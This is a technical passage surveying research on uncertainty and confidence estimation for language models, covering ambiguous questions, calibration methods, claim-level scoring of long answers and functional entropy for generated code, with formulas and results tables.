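Disagreement can also come from the question, as in the Super Bowl example. Kang and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data or the question, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Only the second is closely tied to hallucination. If $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for its training data, the entropy of the answer is the sum of the two:

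$$\underbrace{H(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,[H(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which parameters are right. For example, two versions of a model might fit the training data equally well. If each gives answers A and B half the time, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one always gives A and the other always gives B, all of it is epistemic. The combined answers split evenly in both cases, so the total entropy is $\log 2$ and a score based on it is the same for both.

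The request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert" has many correct answers. If a model gives four of them equally often and no others, each has a probability of 0.25, and a resample matches it a quarter of the time. These correct answers therefore get scores that would suggest an error on a question with only one correct answer.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this with matched questions. They started from *MAQA* (2024), a set of questions with several correct answers, and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. One has a single correct answer, another asks for any one of several correct answers, and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. People checked and corrected the results, which left 539 sets of three. The researchers applied 16 uncertainty measures to answers from GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models. The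 table gives average prediction-rejection ratios (PRR).

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Joint token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All 16 measures got worse in both of the harder settings. Several right answers made correct responses look doubtful, as in the desert example. Unclear questions caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They chose one reading and answered it, often consistently and with high token probabilities. Their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. (This comparison doesn't show that removing a detail from a question makes a model more confident.)

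Goloburda and colleagues counted an answer to an unclear question as wrong unless it asked for clarification, even if the model guessed the intended meaning. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) instead accept an answer that fits any valid reading. For example, they count both "dyslexia" and "anagram" as correct answers to "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The same answer can therefore be an error in one study and correct in the other, so a calibrator fitted under one rule would give the wrong probabilities under the other.

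Ambiguity also affects some question sets less than others. The measures' AUROC fell much more between single-answer and multiple-answer questions on *MAQA*'s world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that often have more than one reading. The paper's explanation is that most AmbigQA questions still ask for a single answer. Goloburda and colleagues found a large loss of performance, but most measures remained well above chance. They also cite a 2025 paper by Tomov and colleagues, *The Illusion of Certainty*, in which uncertainty measures were almost useless on ambiguous questions.

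### Separate conversions for ambiguous questions

Better conversion can help here if the system can identify ambiguous questions. Suppose answers with an agreement score of 0.5 are correct 40% of the time on clear questions and 90% of the time on questions with several right answers. If half of these answers come from each type of question, a single calibrator gives them all 0.65, which is wrong for both types. A separate calibrator for each type would give 0.40 and 0.90.

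Staliūnaitė and colleagues do something similar. They train one error predictor, $E_u$, on unambiguous questions and another, $E_a$, on ambiguous ones, and mix their outputs according to the estimated probability $\hat{a}$ that the question is ambiguous:

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x)$$

Here $x$ contains the answer's uncertainty scores. They tested this method and a simpler one, which adjusts the score according to ambiguity, on five open-weight models. Adding information about ambiguity raised PRR by more than 0.10 for some measures on standard datasets. It even helped on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions turned out to be ambiguous, although the dataset isn't meant to contain any.

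Some of these tests used the true ambiguity labels, which an operator wouldn't have and which are difficult to estimate. On AmbigQA, each of the six uncertainty measures identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B, while classifiers that used the model's internal state reached 0.71 to 0.73. The uncertainty scores therefore barely distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous question from disagreement caused by the model's ignorance.

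Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked inside the model for a better signal. They used pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear, and averaged the difference between the model's internal states:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(x_i^{\text{ambiguous}}) - h(x_i^{\text{clear}})\Big)$$

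where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents sentence $x$ at one layer of the model. Adding $v$ to the internal state should make the model treat its input as more ambiguous. When they asked in what year the current Dalai Lama was born, the model normally said that the question was unambiguous. With the vector added, it said that the title could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held it. The effect was stronger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, but it was weak, and adding the vector improved calibration only sporadically.

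They then used these directions in further training, with a method called DART. For training example $i$, it minimises

$$(1-\lambda_i)\,\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda_i\,\big\lVert (I-P)(h_i - h_{0,i})\big\rVert^2$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_i$, is the usual loss for predicting the right answer. In the second part, $h_i - h_{0,i}$ is the change in the model's internal state since training began, and $I-P$ keeps only the part of that change outside the ambiguity directions. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the model's current probability for the right answer. When this probability is high, training mostly discourages changes unrelated to ambiguity.

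For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, the confidence score was the length-normalised probability. Smooth calibration error is a form of ECE that needs no bins. The last column measures how much the answers overlap with the references.

| Version of the model | Smooth calibration error | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Ambiguity vector added | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
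| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The ambiguity directions did better than random ones, so they seem to contribute something, but they improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.037, with slightly worse answers. Nikas and colleagues write that DART helps mainly by reducing overconfidence, and a model can become less overconfident without learning which questions are ambiguous. They also caution that the directions may not represent ambiguity itself. On multiple-choice questions, Platt scaling and other ordinary calibrators also greatly reduced the error, and often worked best combined with fine-tuning.

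### What a score for ten claims means

Even a clear question can have an answer that is partly right. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60. The expected share of correct claims is 0.95. Both numbers are accurate, and either could be reported as the answer's confidence score, as could the probability of the claim least likely to be correct.

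| Meaning of the score | Ten claims at 0.95 | Nine claims at 0.99, one at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is correct (independent claims) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Expected share of correct claims | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weakest claim is correct | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The expected share of correct claims is the same for both answers, although the second contains a claim that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Scoring each answer by its weakest claim reveals this, but it gives the first answer 0.95 even though that answer has a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

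If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being correct, the expected share of correct claims is 0.95 whether or not the claims are independent. The chance that all ten are correct does depend on how their errors are related. It would be 0.95 if the claims were always either all correct or all wrong, and 0.50 if no answer ever contained more than one error. A list of drug doses probably calls for the chance that everything is correct, while the expected share may be enough for background reading. A calibrator can convert a score into either number if it has the right labels. To estimate the chance that everything is correct, it needs answers graded as entirely correct or not, and to estimate the expected share, it needs the share of correct claims in each answer.

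### Scoring claims one at a time

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that split an answer into sentences or claims, score each one and combine the scores. Five models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about science and geography, with ten resamples for each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

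The simplest claim scorer asks how strongly each full resample supports a claim $c$:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, c)$$

where $p_e(y_j, c)$ is the NLI model's probability that resample $y_j$ entails the claim. As with short answers, entailment can penalise a true detail that the resamples leave out. In the tests, though, entailment separated true from false claims better than non-contradiction did for every model and dataset, so a missing claim is apparently a useful sign of doubt.

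Two other methods require more computation. One links each claim to the resampled answers that support it and scores the claim by its position in the resulting network. The other turns each claim into a question and measures agreement among new answers to it.

| Method | Extra generations for an answer with 25 claims | Best AUROC, biographies | Best AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
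| Entailment by resamples | 11 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims | 31 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Question for each claim | 176 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The ranges cover the five models. The network was at most slightly better than simple entailment. The question method did badly partly because many claims lead to questions with several right answers. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might lead to the question of what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the answers can disagree even though the claim is true.

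Scoring whole sentences worked less well, with a best AUROC of 0.716, because one sentence can mix true and false claims. In the biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of its claims right but only 46% of its sentences. With about five claims per sentence, independent errors would leave about 20% of sentences correct. Errors probably cluster in some sentences, although varying sentence lengths and differences in which claims counted also affect the comparison. If so, multiplying claim probabilities as if they were independent would underestimate the chance that a long answer is entirely correct.

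Few of the claim scorers had an ECE below 0.1, so their raw scores are poor estimates of probability. Claim scores need calibration before anyone multiplies them, because small errors compound. If claims scored 0.95 are correct 90% of the time, the chance that ten independent claims are all correct is 0.35 instead of 0.60. An operator may also have to check calibration separately for different parts of an answer, since calibration on SALT varied with an item's position in the output.

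Bouchard and colleagues scored whole answers by averaging the claim scores, then compared the result with the share of claims graded correct. On the biographies, the correlation for entailment was 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model. Length-normalised token probability correlated at only 0.03 for both Gemini models, but at 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Using the lowest claim score instead of the average reduced correlations by 0.10 to 0.17, as one would expect when the target is itself an average. The test doesn't show which method best predicts whether an answer is free of errors, and Bouchard and colleagues accept that the minimum may suit high-risk uses better.

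Claim scores also make it possible to remove the doubtful parts of an answer. When the researchers dropped the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims from the biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones and 27 of the 72 true ones. A language model then rewrites the answer from the remaining claims. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the new text may seem more certain than it should, because readers no longer see what was doubtful, so their library keeps the original answer and all the claim scores.

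### Programs that do the same thing

A program can be as long as a biography, but its score has a clearer meaning because tests usually grade the program as a whole. Comparing programs is harder. Two programs can produce the same result from different text, for example when one adds up a list with a loop and the other uses a built-in function. Changing "<" to "<=" adds only one character but can make a program fail.

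*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to judge whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. Its functional equivalence rate is calculated like the exact match rate, but counts two programs as a match when the model judges that they would, even if their wording differs.

Functional entropy groups all $m+1$ programs by the same test, then applies the semantic entropy formula. The researchers tested these scores on 1,055 problems in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in the database language SQL, with ten resamples from each of five models. The table gives AUROCs, and where it shows a single number, that number is the average over the models.

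| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Lowest token-entropy score | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy with an NLI model | 0.50–0.53, but 0.74 for one model | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |

The NLI model put nearly all programs into one group, regardless of what the programs did, so most of them got the same score. Replacing the equivalence test fixed this without changing the formula. Functional equivalence scores had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language. The advantage was large in Python and small in Java, where two of the wins were by less than 0.005.

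Functional entropy was well calibrated in Python, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.15, but less so in Java (0.16 to 0.22). A low ECE can be misleading because the score may still separate correct from incorrect answers poorly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 91% of the Python problems, length-normalised probability had an ECE of 0.015 but an AUROC of 0.58, while functional entropy had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.83.

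The model that compares the programs also makes mistakes. When it called two programs equivalent, running them confirmed this at least 93% of the time. More often, it called programs different when they did the same thing. This affected 10% to 18% of Python programs and possibly as many as 45% of SQL queries. The original program's score is then too low, but the AUROCs in the table already include this effect. Five resamples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most settings.

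If every resample contains the same bug, the programs are functionally equivalent and get a score of 1. Good tests can expose such a bug because they compare a program's output with the required result. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running tests when good ones and a safe environment are available, and using functional entropy otherwise.
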